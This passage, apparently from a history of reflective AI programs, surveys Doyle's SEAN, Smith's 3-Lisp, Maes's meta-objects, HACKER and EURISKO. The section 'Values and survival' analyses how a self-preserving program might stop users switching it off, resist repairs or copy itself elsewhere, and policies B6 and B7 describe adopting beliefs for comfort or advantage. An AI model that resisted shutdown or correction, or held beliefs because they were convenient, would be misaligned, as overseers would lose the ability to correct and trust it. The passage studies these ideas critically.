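4. Two intentions are now on the frontier: telling the staff, and MACRO-TORPID's third step, which is to choose what to work on. MICRO-TORPID works only on the step from MACRO-TORPID. The resulting deliberation has one option, so the program chooses to tell the staff.
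5. The method statements list two ways of doing so, sending a notice and telephoning everyone. The program deliberates and chooses the notice.
6. It marks the intention as active, runs SEND-NOTICE and records the action in ME.
7. It reaches the intention to continue, and MICRO-TORPID adds a new copy of MACRO-TORPID.

The cycle leaves a record of the intentions the program considered and the one it chose. The program can use this record later to find out why a decision went wrong.

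A program can also change interpreters, because continuing is an ordinary intention with its own methods. A plan for a delicate task can begin by switching to TORPID. The plan's last step can make a faster interpreter, which keeps fewer records, the default for what follows. Doyle tested several versions of his interpreter on small problems, but none was as complex as this design.

### Where deciding how to decide comes to an end

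SEAN's deliberations are themselves made up of actions, so if it deliberated about every action it would never finish deciding how to decide.

MICRO-TORPID stops this regress in the interpreter. MACRO-TORPID's steps have a fixed order, which leaves little to decide, so MICRO-TORPID takes the next step without deliberating. The deliberation procedure has its own stopping point. Robbie uses policies about doors and politeness to decide what to do, and further policies to decide whether to keep thinking about it. If these leave several ways to proceed, SEAN uses a fixed order of preference: apply another policy, do some other part of the deliberation, settle on an option, delay, reject.

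Doyle thought it would be more elegant to use the same deliberation procedure at every level, with policies for when to stop, but he did not work this out. His 1978 proposal gives an example of such a policy from NASL. A program stuck on a problem can often make progress by restating it, but it should not normally try to restate the task of restating the problem.

Doyle intended SEAN to be able to analyse and modify its primitives, including MICRO-TORPID, so this fixed procedure at the bottom need not conflict with his warning against levels that a program can never examine. While MICRO-TORPID is running, however, SEAN cannot consider whether MACRO-TORPID's next step is worth taking, or whether MICRO-TORPID is looking for intentions in a sensible way.

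The deliberation procedure is supposed to yield to more urgent matters, but MICRO-TORPID ignores every intention that does not come from MACRO-TORPID. An urgent intention that arrived during a long deliberation would therefore have to wait for the deliberation to finish. Doyle did not specify how the interpreter should choose between deliberating and other business, and expected only that the choice would normally be simple. Robbie has to make this choice in the example, where he stops opening the door when he sees someone coming. TORPID as described could not do this, because its only contact with the outside world is through its primitives or a user who interrupts it.

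### Comparison with numerical utility

In much of decision theory, a decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Doyle objected to putting all values on one scale. He also applied this objection to Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which the decision-maker accepts an option that is good enough. This is easier than finding the best option, but the decision-maker still measures every option in the same units. Doyle made a related objection to Davis's meta-rules, which combine weights without recording reasons. NASL did not use weights, but it only eliminated, kept or combined options until one remained, so there were no reasons to argue about.

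In SEAN, two reasons can conflict without a policy that relates them. The farmer dividing his land might find that fairness supports one division and a promise supports another. If he has no view on which matters more in this case, every option remains in conflict. SEAN can represent this state accurately but may still have to act.

When there is time, the program can delay the decision, reject it or look for a better question. When there is pressure to decide and nothing is left to consider, it follows Doyle's sample policies and picks at random from the options in conflict, or from the undecided ones if there are no conflicts. If every option is unacceptable, it picks one of those at random or rejects the decision. A program that maximises utility would lack an answer only when there was an exact tie. But if its numbers were arbitrary, its choice would be too, and nothing would indicate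 this, whereas SEAN's record would show that it had found no good basis for choosing.

Its preferences can also run in a circle. Numbers cannot, because if u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), then u(A) > u(C). Doyle's example is a voter who prefers candidate A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A. If the voter compares each new candidate with the current favourite, the result depends on the order:

| Order in which the candidates appear | First comparison | Second comparison | Choice |
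|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| B, A, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| A, C, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |

Considering all three candidates at once does not help. Suppose that each has one reason in its favour, that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that a PREFER policy lets the reason for the preferred candidate defeat the reason for the other. If the reason for A holds, it defeats the reason for B. The reason for C then holds and defeats the reason for A. Assuming instead that the reason for A is defeated leads to the conclusion that it holds. No assignment is consistent, so SEAN has to form an intention to give up one of the preferences. If just two options are each preferred to the other, there are two consistent assignments, and the Reason Maintenance System accepts whichever preference came first.

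SEAN's method also has no natural way to represent how much a reason matters. An option with five important reasons for it and one trivial reason against it is in conflict, while an option with one trivial reason for it and none against it is acceptable. SEAN would choose the second option unless someone supplied a policy that defeats the trivial objection to the first. The method has no natural way to represent probability either, so a small risk and a large one each produce one reason unless a policy treats them differently.

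Policies can still use numbers. Doyle suggested that a policy for buying tuna could compute the unit prices and construct a reason for buying the cheapest can. Another policy could then defeat that reason, for instance because the brand was disappointing last time. Doyle thought decision theory addressed different questions, and he regarded his approach as largely separate from it. A program that had to weigh risks, as a doctor or an investor does, would need to draw on both.

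### How does a desire become an intention?

Doyle left many details of this design for later work, including how SEAN should recognise that a policy is relevant to a decision and how it should choose among quick and careful ways of applying one. His vocabulary for delaying a decision did not distinguish delaying it for one step from delaying it until some information arrives.

The most important gap is in MACRO-TORPID's first step, where SEAN forms intentions from its desires. In the proposed version, a general policy makes the pursuit of each desire an option, and other policies provide reasons for or against it. Reasons against it might be that SEAN lacks the resources or that the desire conflicts with something SEAN already intends. SEAN then forms an intention for every desire that has good reasons for it and none against it. This could produce no new intentions, or one for every desire.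 Normally, SEAN would pursue all of its desires eventually.

Doyle called this proposal "initial, and likely unsatisfactory", and his treatment of the whole subject "most cavalier". He had found little about the subject in the literature on practical reasoning. He specified where the step belongs and which procedure performs it, but not which policies a sensible program would have, although those policies determine whether the program takes on too much or too little.

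Comparing a new desire with existing commitments is especially hard. Doyle kept the decision about desires separate from the choice of what to work on next, partly because he thought it made no sense to compare a desire with an intention. Suppose SEAN intends to finish a report today and then acquires a strong desire to visit a friend. Only the desire has a strength. Doyle suggested that a program could compare two intentions through the desires they came from, and SEAN could use the same method here if the reasons for its intention to finish the report lead back to a desire. But an intention that the user enters directly, such as telling the staff about the meeting, may have no desire behind it, and SEAN would then have nothing to compare with the new desire.

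## How can a program inspect and change its own execution?

While SEAN runs a primitive such as MICRO-TORPID, it cannot examine the step it has reached or decide to do something else. By contrast, a running program in Brian Cantwell Smith's Lisp dialect, 3-Lisp, can obtain a description of what its interpreter is doing, change the description and have the interpreter continue from the changed version. Smith (1982) presented the language in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*.

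3-Lisp began as an offshoot of MANTIQ, a language meant to describe its own structures and operations in declarative statements. Smith had spent most of five years on MANTIQ after his work on KRL in 1976. In February 1981 he decided to work out part of the problem in Lisp, which programmers already understood. He had a working version within weeks but needed the rest of the year to explain in English why it worked as it did. The experience led him to reject the common view that writing a program forces people to make their ideas explicit. His design rested on a theory of what Lisp expressions mean, but nothing in the code stated that theory. A fully reflective language would have to contain such a statement, and he expected that to take a long time.

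### Smith's two hypotheses

The thesis opens with an assumption behind much of AI, which Smith called the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two versions of it. In the second version, any intelligent process in a machine contains structures that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally read the structures as statements of what the process knows.
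- Whatever observers make of them, the structures play an essential part in causing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

The first version adds that the process responds only to the shape of the structures, not to their meaning. For example, the program only matches HORSE(Dobbin) against the left-hand side of a rule, even though an observer reads it as a statement about an animal.

The reflection hypothesis extends this idea to the program itself. Smith argued that if a program can reason about the world through an internal interpreter that manipulates representations of the world, then a program can reason about itself in the same way, using representations of its own operations and structures.

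This hypothesis says that such a program is possible, but leaves open how the representations must be connected to the operations.

### What reflection requires

Smith's *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) sets out three requirements for a program that reasons about itself: a theory of itself, a causal connection between that theory and its behaviour, and a suitable vantage point. One example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. He needs a description of what he was doing when the canoe turned over, since his name or a general description of himself would not help. His conclusions have to change how he paddles. He also needs a place to think, separate from the paddling but close enough to make out the details.

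Pattie Maes, a researcher in Brussels, defined a reflective system in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) as one that is about itself in a causally connected way. The causal connection has to work in both directions. Maes illustrated this with a program that controls a robot arm and stores a description of the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the description changes, and if the program changes the description, the arm moves.

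Debugging programs already came close to this. A debugger can read and alter the stack, where the Lisp system keeps its record of unfinished procedure calls. The stack always describes the program's execution accurately because the system uses it to run the program. However, the debugger's own calls usually go on the same stack, so its programmer has to keep it from interfering with itself. The debugger also depends on details of one implementation. Smith wanted the language itself to provide this kind of connection between description and execution, along with a vantage point that kept inspecting the program separate from running it.

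### What a reflective procedure receives

At any moment, the state of a Lisp computation has two parts apart from the expression that the interpreter is working on. The environment gives the current values of the variables. The continuation is what the interpreter will do with the result. Suppose that x is 4 and the interpreter is working through

(+ 2 (* 3 x))

When the interpreter reaches (* 3 x), the environment includes the value 4 for x, and the continuation is to add 2 and return the sum. An ordinary Lisp program cannot access either, although the interpreter depends on both.

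The interpreter of 3-Lisp is itself a 34-line 3-Lisp program. Its main procedure, NORMALISE, takes an expression, an environment and a continuation. It treats numbers, variables and calls to ordinary procedures much as EVAL does, except that it passes each result to the continuation. When it reaches a call to a reflective procedure, it runs that procedure as part of the interpreter and gives it the unprocessed argument expressions, the environment and the continuation.

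The rule for reflective procedures takes up one line of the program, which Smith called "the essence of 3-Lisp". A programmer can write new reflective procedures and so add to what the interpreter does. The simplest useful one is

(define QUIT (lambda reflect [[] env cont] 'QUIT!))

The word "reflect" marks the procedure as reflective. The square brackets contain names for its three inputs, and the first is an empty list because QUIT takes no arguments. QUIT returns the symbol QUIT! without using the continuation. In (+ 2 (QUIT)), the continuation is to add 2, so the addition never happens and the whole computation ends.

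### An error exit, step by step

A program often needs to abandon part of a calculation without stopping altogether. Many Lisps have a built-in operation for this, called CATCH. In 3-Lisp, a user can define CATCH as a reflective procedure. Smith's example is

(+ 2 (catch punt (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1) (punt 15) (- x 1))))))

If x is 3, the program divides 4 by 2, multiplies the result by 3 and adds 2, which gives 8. If x is 1, the same calculation would divide by zero, so the program calls PUNT instead:

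1. The interpreter reaches the call to CATCH. The continuation at this point is to add 2 and return the sum.
2. CATCH receives this continuation, together with the name "punt" and the unprocessed expression that begins with the multiplication.
3. CATCH makes an environment in which "punt" names a new reflective procedure. This procedure keeps the continuation from step 1.
4. CATCH calls NORMALISE on the multiplication, in the new environment.
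5. The interpreter finds that x is 1 and reaches (punt 15). The continuation is now to divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, add 2 and return the sum.
6. PUNT receives this longer continuation but ignores it. It passes 15 to the continuation from step 1.
7. The program adds 2 to 15 and returns 17.

The code that calls PUNT does not mention continuations. The program can also use ordinary procedures until it needs the exit, because 3-Lisp makes the continuation available partway through a computation, even if no earlier code referred to it.

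Users can also define IF, the conditional in this example, as a reflective procedure. An ordinary procedure would not work, because the interpreter would work out all three arguments first, including the alternative that the program is supposed to skip. A reflective IF receives the three expressions unprocessed. It calls NORMALISE on the test, with a new continuation that uses the result to pick one of the other two expressions. It then calls NORMALISE on that expression alone, with the original environment and continuation.

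Reflective procedures can also use the environment. In *Computational reflection*, Maes gave an example program that divides x by y but treats y as 1 if it has no value. The reflective procedure receives the name y rather than its value, and looks up that name in the environment. If x is 36, the program returns 3 when y is 12, and 36 when y has no value.

A reflective procedure needs to handle expressions without confusing them with what they stand for. Smith argued that ordinary Lisp encourages this confusion. The expression '2 refers to the numeral 2, which is a symbol and not a number, yet all the Lisps he knew evaluated (+ 1 '2) to 3. He therefore replaced evaluation with simplification, in which the interpreter returns the simplest expression that refers to the same thing as the original. It simplifies (+ 1 2) to 3 but leaves '2 unchanged. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation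 of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, pointed out that reflection and simplification are independent, so a language could have reflective procedures and keep ordinary evaluation.

### An infinite tower of interpreters

Reflective procedures run as part of the interpreter, which is itself a 3-Lisp program and so needs an interpreter to run it. In Smith's design, another copy of the same interpreter runs it, a further copy runs that one, and so on without end. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, and the interpreter that runs level 1 is at level 2. Each level has its own environment and continuation.

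Under this arrangement, PUNT has a separate continuation at level 1, so it can examine the continuation of the user's program and decide what to do with it without accidentally disturbing it. If PUNT called a reflective procedure, that procedure would run at level 2 and receive PUNT's continuation.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters. Des Rivières, who worked with Smith on the implementation, observed that almost all of them are doing nothing of interest. He called a level "boring" if it processes only the interpreter's own code, and defined a program's degree of introspection as the lowest number such that every level above it is boring:

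| Degree | Levels that run the user's code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A program with no reflective procedures of its own |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | A program that calls a new reflective procedure |
| 3 | 0, 1 and 2 | A program whose new reflective procedure calls another one |

A conventional Lisp implementation can run a program of degree 1 directly. To run a program of degree 2, it can run one copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter, which runs the program. In general, a program of degree n needs n − 1 copies of the interpreter between it and the Lisp implementation.

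The degree is usually unknown in advance, so the implementation starts with 1. When it reaches a user-written reflective procedure, it could start again with one more copy of the interpreter. A better method, which des Rivières called shifting up, is to work out what state that copy would be in if it had been running from the start, create that state and continue from there. Each extra copy can slow the program by orders of magnitude, so the implementation should shift down when the higher level is doing only routine work. Shifting down is harder because the user's code may have left something at the higher level that has to take effect later, which des Rivières compared to a time bomb.

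The implementation can work out the missing state because of how Smith wrote the interpreter. A procedure that calls another and then has more work to do must leave a record of where to resume. In the 3-Lisp interpreter, the important calls come last in each procedure, so they leave no such record. The interpreter passes along everything it needs in the expression, environment and continuation. A copy that has only run the interpreter's code has therefore accumulated no state, and the implementation can create that copy when needed. According to Smith, the program that does this takes about 50 lines.

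A program that kept reflecting at ever higher levels would never finish. Des Rivières thought this acceptable, since programmers already accept that a procedure that keeps calling itself may never finish. The tower thus comes close to what Doyle wanted for reasoning, where every level can be inspected but only a few are inspected at a time. A fixed program still runs underneath the tower, and Maes held that every reflective system must have some such kernel, which the system cannot make explicit and change. The tower also does not explain primitives such as addition, because a level that has to add two numbers passes the addition to the level above.

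### What the interpreter leaves implicit

3-Lisp gives a program access to its environment and continuation, but not to error handling, input and output, or the recovery of unused memory. The designer could choose differently what to include. For example, if the interpreter had not passed continuations explicitly, users could not have defined QUIT or CATCH.

Maes compared three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter to show how the choice of description limits a program. The first treats the interpreter as a single procedure that takes an expression, an environment and a continuation as inputs. A program using it can act before and after each evaluation but cannot change how evaluation works. The second has a separate case for each kind of expression, so a program can change the rules for finding a variable's value, but this description includes no continuation to modify. The third describes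 registers and memory addresses, which is useful for measuring time and space, but it doesn't show how the interpreter calls itself. Following Smith, Maes called this the "theory relativity" of reflection. No description is best for every purpose, and a more detailed one can leave out something that a simpler one includes.

### How EMYCIN added reflection ad hoc

Many programs of the time needed some information about their own state, and their designers usually handled each need as a special case. Maes took an example from EMYCIN, a general system for building programs like MYCIN. Under one medical rule, if the program does not know whether any factors interfere with the patient's bleeding, it concludes that there are definitely none. The rule tests what the program knows in order to draw a conclusion about the patient, and EMYCIN's term for it was a "self-referencing rule".

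The rule gives a sensible default only if the program has already tried every other way to find such factors. If the rule ran first, it would exclude them before the program had looked. EMYCIN's rules had no fixed order in principle, so its designers added special code to the interpreter to hold back self-referencing rules until the regular rules had run. Maes called this code "obscure". People writing rules could use it but could not change it or write a rule about when to apply defaults.

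SEAN could treat the same default as an assumption with "there are interfering factors" in its outlist. The order of the rules would then matter less, because the Reason Maintenance System would withdraw the assumption if the program found such a factor later. 3-Lisp would instead let a programmer write the special ordering as part of the program, but the programmer would still have to work out what it should be.

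Another of Maes's examples shows a program responding to its own execution. A procedure in Zetalisp searches upwards through a graph of nodes for one with a given attribute. If the graph contains a loop by mistake, the search continues until the stack fills up. The programmer can set a monitor that interrupts the search when the stack is full and checks the graph for a loop. If it finds one, the program stops and reports it. If the graph is just very large, the program enlarges the stack and continues. Zetalisp supports this through a fixed set of events that its designers chose, while 3-Lisp lets users define comparable operations.

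### Maes's meta-objects

Maes wanted reflection to be a general feature of programming languages, and built the language 3-KRS to show how this could work. 3-KRS is object-oriented, so its programs consist of objects that combine data with procedures. Each object has a meta-object that describes how the object works, including how it prints and how it inherits properties from other objects.

Earlier object-oriented languages mixed these two kinds of information. If an object representing a book had an entry called "author", the entry could mean either the author of the book or the programmer who created the object. In 3-KRS, the book's author belongs in the object and the programmer's name in the meta-object.

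Replacing an object's meta-object changes the object's behaviour. For example, 3-KRS normally allows an object to inherit from only one other object, but Maes wanted Mickey Mouse to inherit from both MOUSE and HUMAN. She gave the Mickey Mouse object a meta-object with a different inheritance procedure and left the rest of the language unchanged. A programmer can also attach a meta-object that prints a message before and after an operation, then remove it when the program works. Maes noted that the usual method, adding print statements to the program and deleting them later, often introduces new errors.

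Meta-objects are objects too, so each has a meta-object of its own. 3-KRS avoids an endless series of meta-objects by creating each one only when it is needed. Before each operation, the interpreter checks whether the meta-object specifies an unusual method. If not, a built-in interpreter performs the operation in the standard way.

In both 3-KRS and 3-Lisp, the self-description is a program for running the system. Maes called this procedural reflection and considered such a description accurate because the system uses it to run. In practice, its accuracy depends on the hidden implementation behaving exactly as the visible interpreter would. Des Rivières later found and repaired an implementation error in the version of 3-Lisp printed in the thesis.

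A description that has to run efficiently may also be awkward to reason about. Maes therefore considered declarative reflection, in which a program contains statements about itself, such as a limit on the time it may take, and the interpreter has to work out how to comply. She said it was still an open question how feasible this was, and placed Weyhrauch's FOL between the two approaches. SEAN's policies are closer to the declarative kind, since they state how the program should decide and the decision procedure applies them.

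Maes also warned that reflection can make programs harder to understand. A reader can no longer predict what a program will do from its text alone, because the program may change its text or its interpreter as it runs. A program that handles its own errors may also hide them from the programmer. If it supplies a value whenever a variable has none, as in her example of division, the programmer may never notice a misspelled variable name. She recommended using reflection with discipline, but said that nobody yet knew what that discipline should be.

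### 3-Lisp and SEAN compared

*Computational Introspection* (Batali, 1983) compares the systems of Smith, Weyhrauch and Doyle, each of which can manipulate representations of its own program and current context. Batali argues that an agent without this ability cannot represent some of the problems it has to solve. In his view, an agent needs a theory of how and why certain actions achieve its goals. Its program should implement this theory, and the agent should be able to represent the theory to itself.

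3-Lisp meets only part of this standard. Its theory of itself describes how an interpreter processes expressions but does not cover goals, desires or values. If the robot that finds a pot of gold on its way to rob a bank were programmed in 3-Lisp, it could examine its continuation, find that robbing the bank comes next and discard that step. But the continuation does not state that the robbery was a means of getting money, so it gives the robot no reason to discard the step.

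| What the program can find out | 3-Lisp | SEAN |
|---|---|---|
| What it has left to do | The continuation | Unfinished intentions |
| What it has already done | No general record | Realization records in ME |
| Why it is taking a step | Nothing beyond what the programmer adds | The reasons for the intention |
| What is happening inside a procedure | Available, except inside Lisp's own primitives | Hidden inside SEAN's primitives |

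A programmer could represent desires and policies as data in 3-Lisp, but would then have to design the rules for acting on them, which is most of what Doyle did. The two designs could in principle complement each other, since 3-Lisp could provide access to the steps inside SEAN's primitives.

Smith wrote in his thesis that no dialect of Lisp, including 3-Lisp, could be a full reflective language. In 1984 he described reflection in the general sense as reasoning about one's behaviour and situation in the world as well as one's internal processes. By 1986, Maes reported, he called systems like 3-Lisp "introspective" and reserved "reflective" for systems that also represented themselves in relation to the world, for instance by considering whether their data accurately described their subject. She added that nobody had built such a system.

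### Smith's later judgement

Smith returned to these problems in *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published in May 2026. He wrote that he had come across several basic confusions about computing while developing his reflective language in the early 1980s, and that his proposed repairs "did not go deep enough". The confusions are between a sign and what it signifies, the concrete and the abstract, and a model and the thing modelled.

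3-Lisp had dealt with one such confusion by separating numerals from numbers. In the book, Smith argued that the problem affects all of computer science. Computers physically manipulate numerals, and saying that they add numbers is an interpretation. Even the division of a computer's memory into program and data is an interpretation. Changing either part may change how the machine behaves, and the bit patterns don't determine whether a change counts as a new program or as new data for the old one.

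This criticism concerns the claim that a program reasons about itself. It does not affect whether QUIT and CATCH work, and Smith mentioned a version of 3-Lisp written in Ruby that still runs. The causal connection ensures that changing a continuation changes what the computer does next. But saying that the continuation is also about the computation requires an account of how structures in a machine come to mean anything, and Smith concluded that computer science did not yet have an adequate one.

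## What happens when a program changes its own beliefs, values and skills?

A 3-Lisp program can change what its interpreter will do next, but nothing in 3-Lisp indicates when a change would be an improvement. Doyle took up this question in the sixth chapter of his thesis, where SEAN deliberately changes its own attitudes and procedures and records its reasons. Doyle thought debugging was hard partly because an ordinary Lisp program keeps no such record when it sets a variable. He warned that the chapter was "exceedingly vague" and said it offered hints for research rather than finished techniques.

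### From noticing a problem to making a change

SEAN's deliberate changes all follow the same steps:

1. While deliberating about what to do, SEAN reflects on its current attitudes and infers some property of them, such as that two beliefs contradict each other.
2. A policy makes this property a reason for considering a change.
3. SEAN deliberates about what to change, using further policies.
4. It forms an intention to make the change.
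5. It carries out the intention. To drop a belief, it defeats the reasons for that belief and may add a reason for the opposite one.

Doyle listed about twenty sample policies for the second step. These are typical:

| Type of attitude | What SEAN notices | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | An action did not have the effects it predicted | Explain why the prediction failed |
| Concept | It has used a log to cross a stream and later a crevasse | Create the concept "bridge" |
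| Desire | A desire leads only to frustration or other bad effects | Give up the desire |
| Intention | The plan behind an intention has lost its justification | Drop the intention, unless it is needed for cleaning up |
| Value | Long deliberations on some question always end the same way | Adopt one policy that settles the question |
| Skill | A procedure has an unexpected but useful effect | Extract a new procedure that produces this effect |

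The third step is often the hardest, because there are usually several ways to remove a conflict. Suppose a program believes it has raised a crane to lift a heavy object, but its sensors report that the object has not moved. The program may have only simulated raising the crane, the sensors may be wrong, or the cable may have snapped. If the conflict had come up during planning, the program could have chosen a different action.

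Doyle phrases one of his policies for choosing which belief to give up as advice to a patient: if you feel cold after taking this drug, blame the drug and not the weather. In routine cases, SEAN should not have to deliberate. For example, when it moves a block, the primitive for moving blocks should also withdraw the belief about the block's old position.

### Beliefs that are pleasant or useful

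Two of the policies for beliefs, which Doyle numbered B6 and B7, allow SEAN to change a belief for reasons other than its accuracy.

Under policy B6, if SEAN's assumptions support an unhappy outlook but the same set of inferences could also support a happier one, SEAN should switch to the happier one. This is harmless if the recorded reasons support both interpretations equally. But Doyle's example also changes the inferences. A man concludes that he is a terrible person because he sings badly. Doyle recommended that he avoid this inference and cultivate others, such as that he should take voice lessons, or that he could earn money by singing until people pay him to stop. The man's original inference is poor, but under the policy SEAN would check only whether the conclusion is unpleasant. A program that monitors a machine could use the same policy to explain away signs that a part is failing.

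Policy B7 recommends avoiding beliefs that might have bad effects in the future. One of Doyle's examples is a business executive who becomes a Republican because the superiors who decide on promotions are Republicans. Another is Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal adopted faith in God because he reasoned that faith would at worst deprive him of some earthly pleasures and might gain him Heaven, while lack of faith risked endless torment.

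SEAN would carry out such a "leap of faith" by adopting the belief as a premise, supported only by the record that SEAN had adopted it. SEAN would also adopt policies to defend the belief whenever it conflicted with other beliefs.

Adopting a belief by choice bypasses the Reason Maintenance System's usual protection of withdrawing a belief once its reasons fail. Doyle noted that Pascal's wager caused his faith but was not a reason on which the faith depended. If Pascal later found a mistake in the wager, SEAN's method would leave the faith in place. The defensive policies would also tend to make SEAN give up other beliefs first, including accurate ones. SEAN could still discover from its records that it had adopted the belief by choice, but only if it had some reason to check them.

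### How HACKER repaired a plan

Doyle's most detailed example of a program changing itself is a redesign of HACKER, a program Sussman described in 1975. HACKER wrote procedures for moving blocks with a simulated one-armed robot. It started with a few primitives, some facts about blocks, general programming techniques, and methods for diagnosing and fixing bugs.

The redesign has three main plans. DEVELOP finds or builds a procedure, CRITICIZE checks it for known faults, and DEBUG tests it and repairs any errors. Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The program could proceed as follows:

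1. DEVELOP finds no procedure for building towers, so it combines two steps it already knows: put A on B, then put B on C.
2. CRITICIZE finds no known fault in this plan.
3. DEBUG simulates the plan. After putting A on B, the robot cannot lift B until it has taken A off again, which undoes the first step.
4. DEBUG identifies the symptom as a "protection violation", since one action has interfered with a condition that the plan still needs.
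5. It compares the steps and their purposes with a set of patterns and finds the underlying bug, "prerequisite clobbers brother goal". Preparing for one step has destroyed the result of another step that serves the same overall aim.
6. If the bug seems likely to recur, DEBUG stores a policy for recognising and fixing it in later plans.
7. It reverses the two steps, so that B goes onto C before A goes onto B. CRITICIZE and DEBUG check the new plan, and DEVELOP compiles it into a faster procedure.

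The diagnosis in step 5 requires knowing the purpose of each step. HACKER had to reconstruct this information from its control stack and other stored data, while SEAN would already have it in its intentions, reasons and record of actions. HACKER is therefore good evidence that a program can use such information to repair itself, at least in a small simulated world.

The method can fail because SEAN would simulate each step from its own description of that step, and an error in the description could hide a bug or suggest one that does not exist. Doyle knew of no work on how a program should decide which bugs are worth remembering. A slip of the finger while dialling a telephone number, for example, does not call for a new policy.

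### Values and survival

DEBUG can compare a procedure with what the procedure is supposed to do, but SEAN has no comparable test for its values. Doyle gave three occasions for changing them: when they have led to a paradox, when the same long deliberation keeps producing the same answer, and when SEAN keeps having to settle a dilemma at random. He did not explore how SEAN should choose the new values, and he knew of nobody who had.

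SEAN would have to judge a new value by its existing policies, possibly including the one it was about to replace. A small change could therefore alter how the program judges the next one. Under another of Doyle's policies, the program could copy the desires of someone it admires, but whom it admires also depends on its current values.

SEAN could also destroy itself. Since it can change all its procedures, it could abandon them all without adopting replacements, and could then neither act nor reverse the change. Doyle wanted machines to have built-in values because of this danger, and he concluded that a program like SEAN must value its own survival.

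Doyle considered how the program might justify these values to itself. It could not cite its other attitudes, because those would need justifying too. The only justification he found was the pragmatic one that programs with other values are less likely to survive. This may explain why surviving programs would value survival, but it gives a program no reason to care about survival unless it already does. Doyle thought such a program would be absurd in the sense Thomas Nagel had described for humans, because it would matter to itself while recognising that its values had no meaning outside its own existence.

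A general concern for survival could bring SEAN into conflict with its users. Its survival policy would give it a reason to stop a user from switching it off, and it might also resist repairs that replaced large parts of it. Other policies could override these reasons, but someone would have to supply those policies, and SEAN would have to keep them.

It is also unclear what would count as survival. Doyle suggested that a program might transmit itself to another computer, with or without ending its previous "self". He also cited Erik Sandewall's proposal that a program replace itself with a "child" made only from its useful parts. Doyle acknowledged that a single self that survives such changes was a convenient fiction.

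A narrower value would be enough to prevent self-deletion. For example, SEAN could have a policy of never deleting its last working procedure for an essential task. This would give it no reason to stop a user from switching it off. Doyle's wording allows for this, since he said that machines should take responsibility for their survival "or other conditions that they are charged with maintaining". But SEAN could revise this policy too, so the policy would not guarantee anything.

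### Doyle's constitutional limits

Doyle developed a mathematical account of self-change with limits in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988). An ideally rational agent would consider every possible change to its beliefs, preferences and plans, and make the one with the highest expected utility. This account is closer to standard decision theory than his thesis was. It also lets an agent choose beliefs partly for their consequences, much as policy B7 does. Doyle observed that people often settle a controversy by choosing the answer they like best.

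No real agent can consider every change. Doyle described two kinds of limits on what it can do:

- The time available limits how much the agent can reason before it acts.
- The agent's constitution limits which states of mind are possible for it. The constitution also determines how well the agent can do without spending time or attention on a decision.

In the paper's notation, *D* is the set of all attitudes the agent might have, and each state of mind is a subset of *D*. The set of possible states, *I*, need not include every subset:

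*I* ⊆ P(*D*)

where P(*D*) is the set of all subsets of *D*.

For example, suppose *D* contains only two attitudes, an intention *a* to delete a procedure and an intention *b* to install a replacement. Its four subsets are ∅, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}. A constitution that excludes {*a*} would prevent the agent from intending to delete the procedure without also intending to replace it. The agent could still fail to install the replacement, so the constitution would need to restrict actions as well as intentions.

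Unlike SEAN's survival policy, a constitution of this kind prevents the agent from reaching an excluded state, whatever its reasons. The agent can also choose some of its own "laws of thought", which determine what reasoning it does automatically. These can help it reason efficiently, but a designer who wants a permanent safeguard has to put it in the part that the agent cannot change. The paper sets aside most implementation questions, including how a program would enforce such limits.

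### EURISKO's editable rules

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford, could change its own heuristics. It searched for new concepts in a subject and for new heuristics to guide the search (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). It stored each heuristic as a "unit", a data structure with named slots for the heuristic's conditions and actions, its creator, its record of successes and its "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. Since ordinary concepts were also units, a heuristic could modify another heuristic in the same way that it modified a concept.

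Lenat had learned the importance of this format from an earlier program, AM, which found mathematical concepts by making small changes to Lisp code. Similar changes to a heuristic written as one large piece of Lisp almost always produced a useless rule. In EURISKO, each slot held a short piece of code with a known purpose, so a change was much more likely to make sense. To improve itself, a program therefore needed both access to its own code and a description that divided the code into meaningful parts.

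EURISKO once tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing "and" with "or" in its test for possible relevance. The new version passed this test much more often but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of any heuristic. Because such rules might be too strict, EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept two of them, one in modified form.

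EURISKO's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat and his colleagues added 146 units describing the game. The program simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. Most other players entered fleets of about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15.

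EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes the program had exploited, but it won again in 1982 with a different fleet, made up mainly of fast, unarmoured ships.

EURISKO succeeded largely by finding oddities in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people and did not affect the ship's ability to fight. Lenat's aim was to win the game, and he acknowledged that such discoveries were mostly useless for designing real ships.

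The program did less well in mathematics, where it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. It could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

### How much did Lenat contribute?

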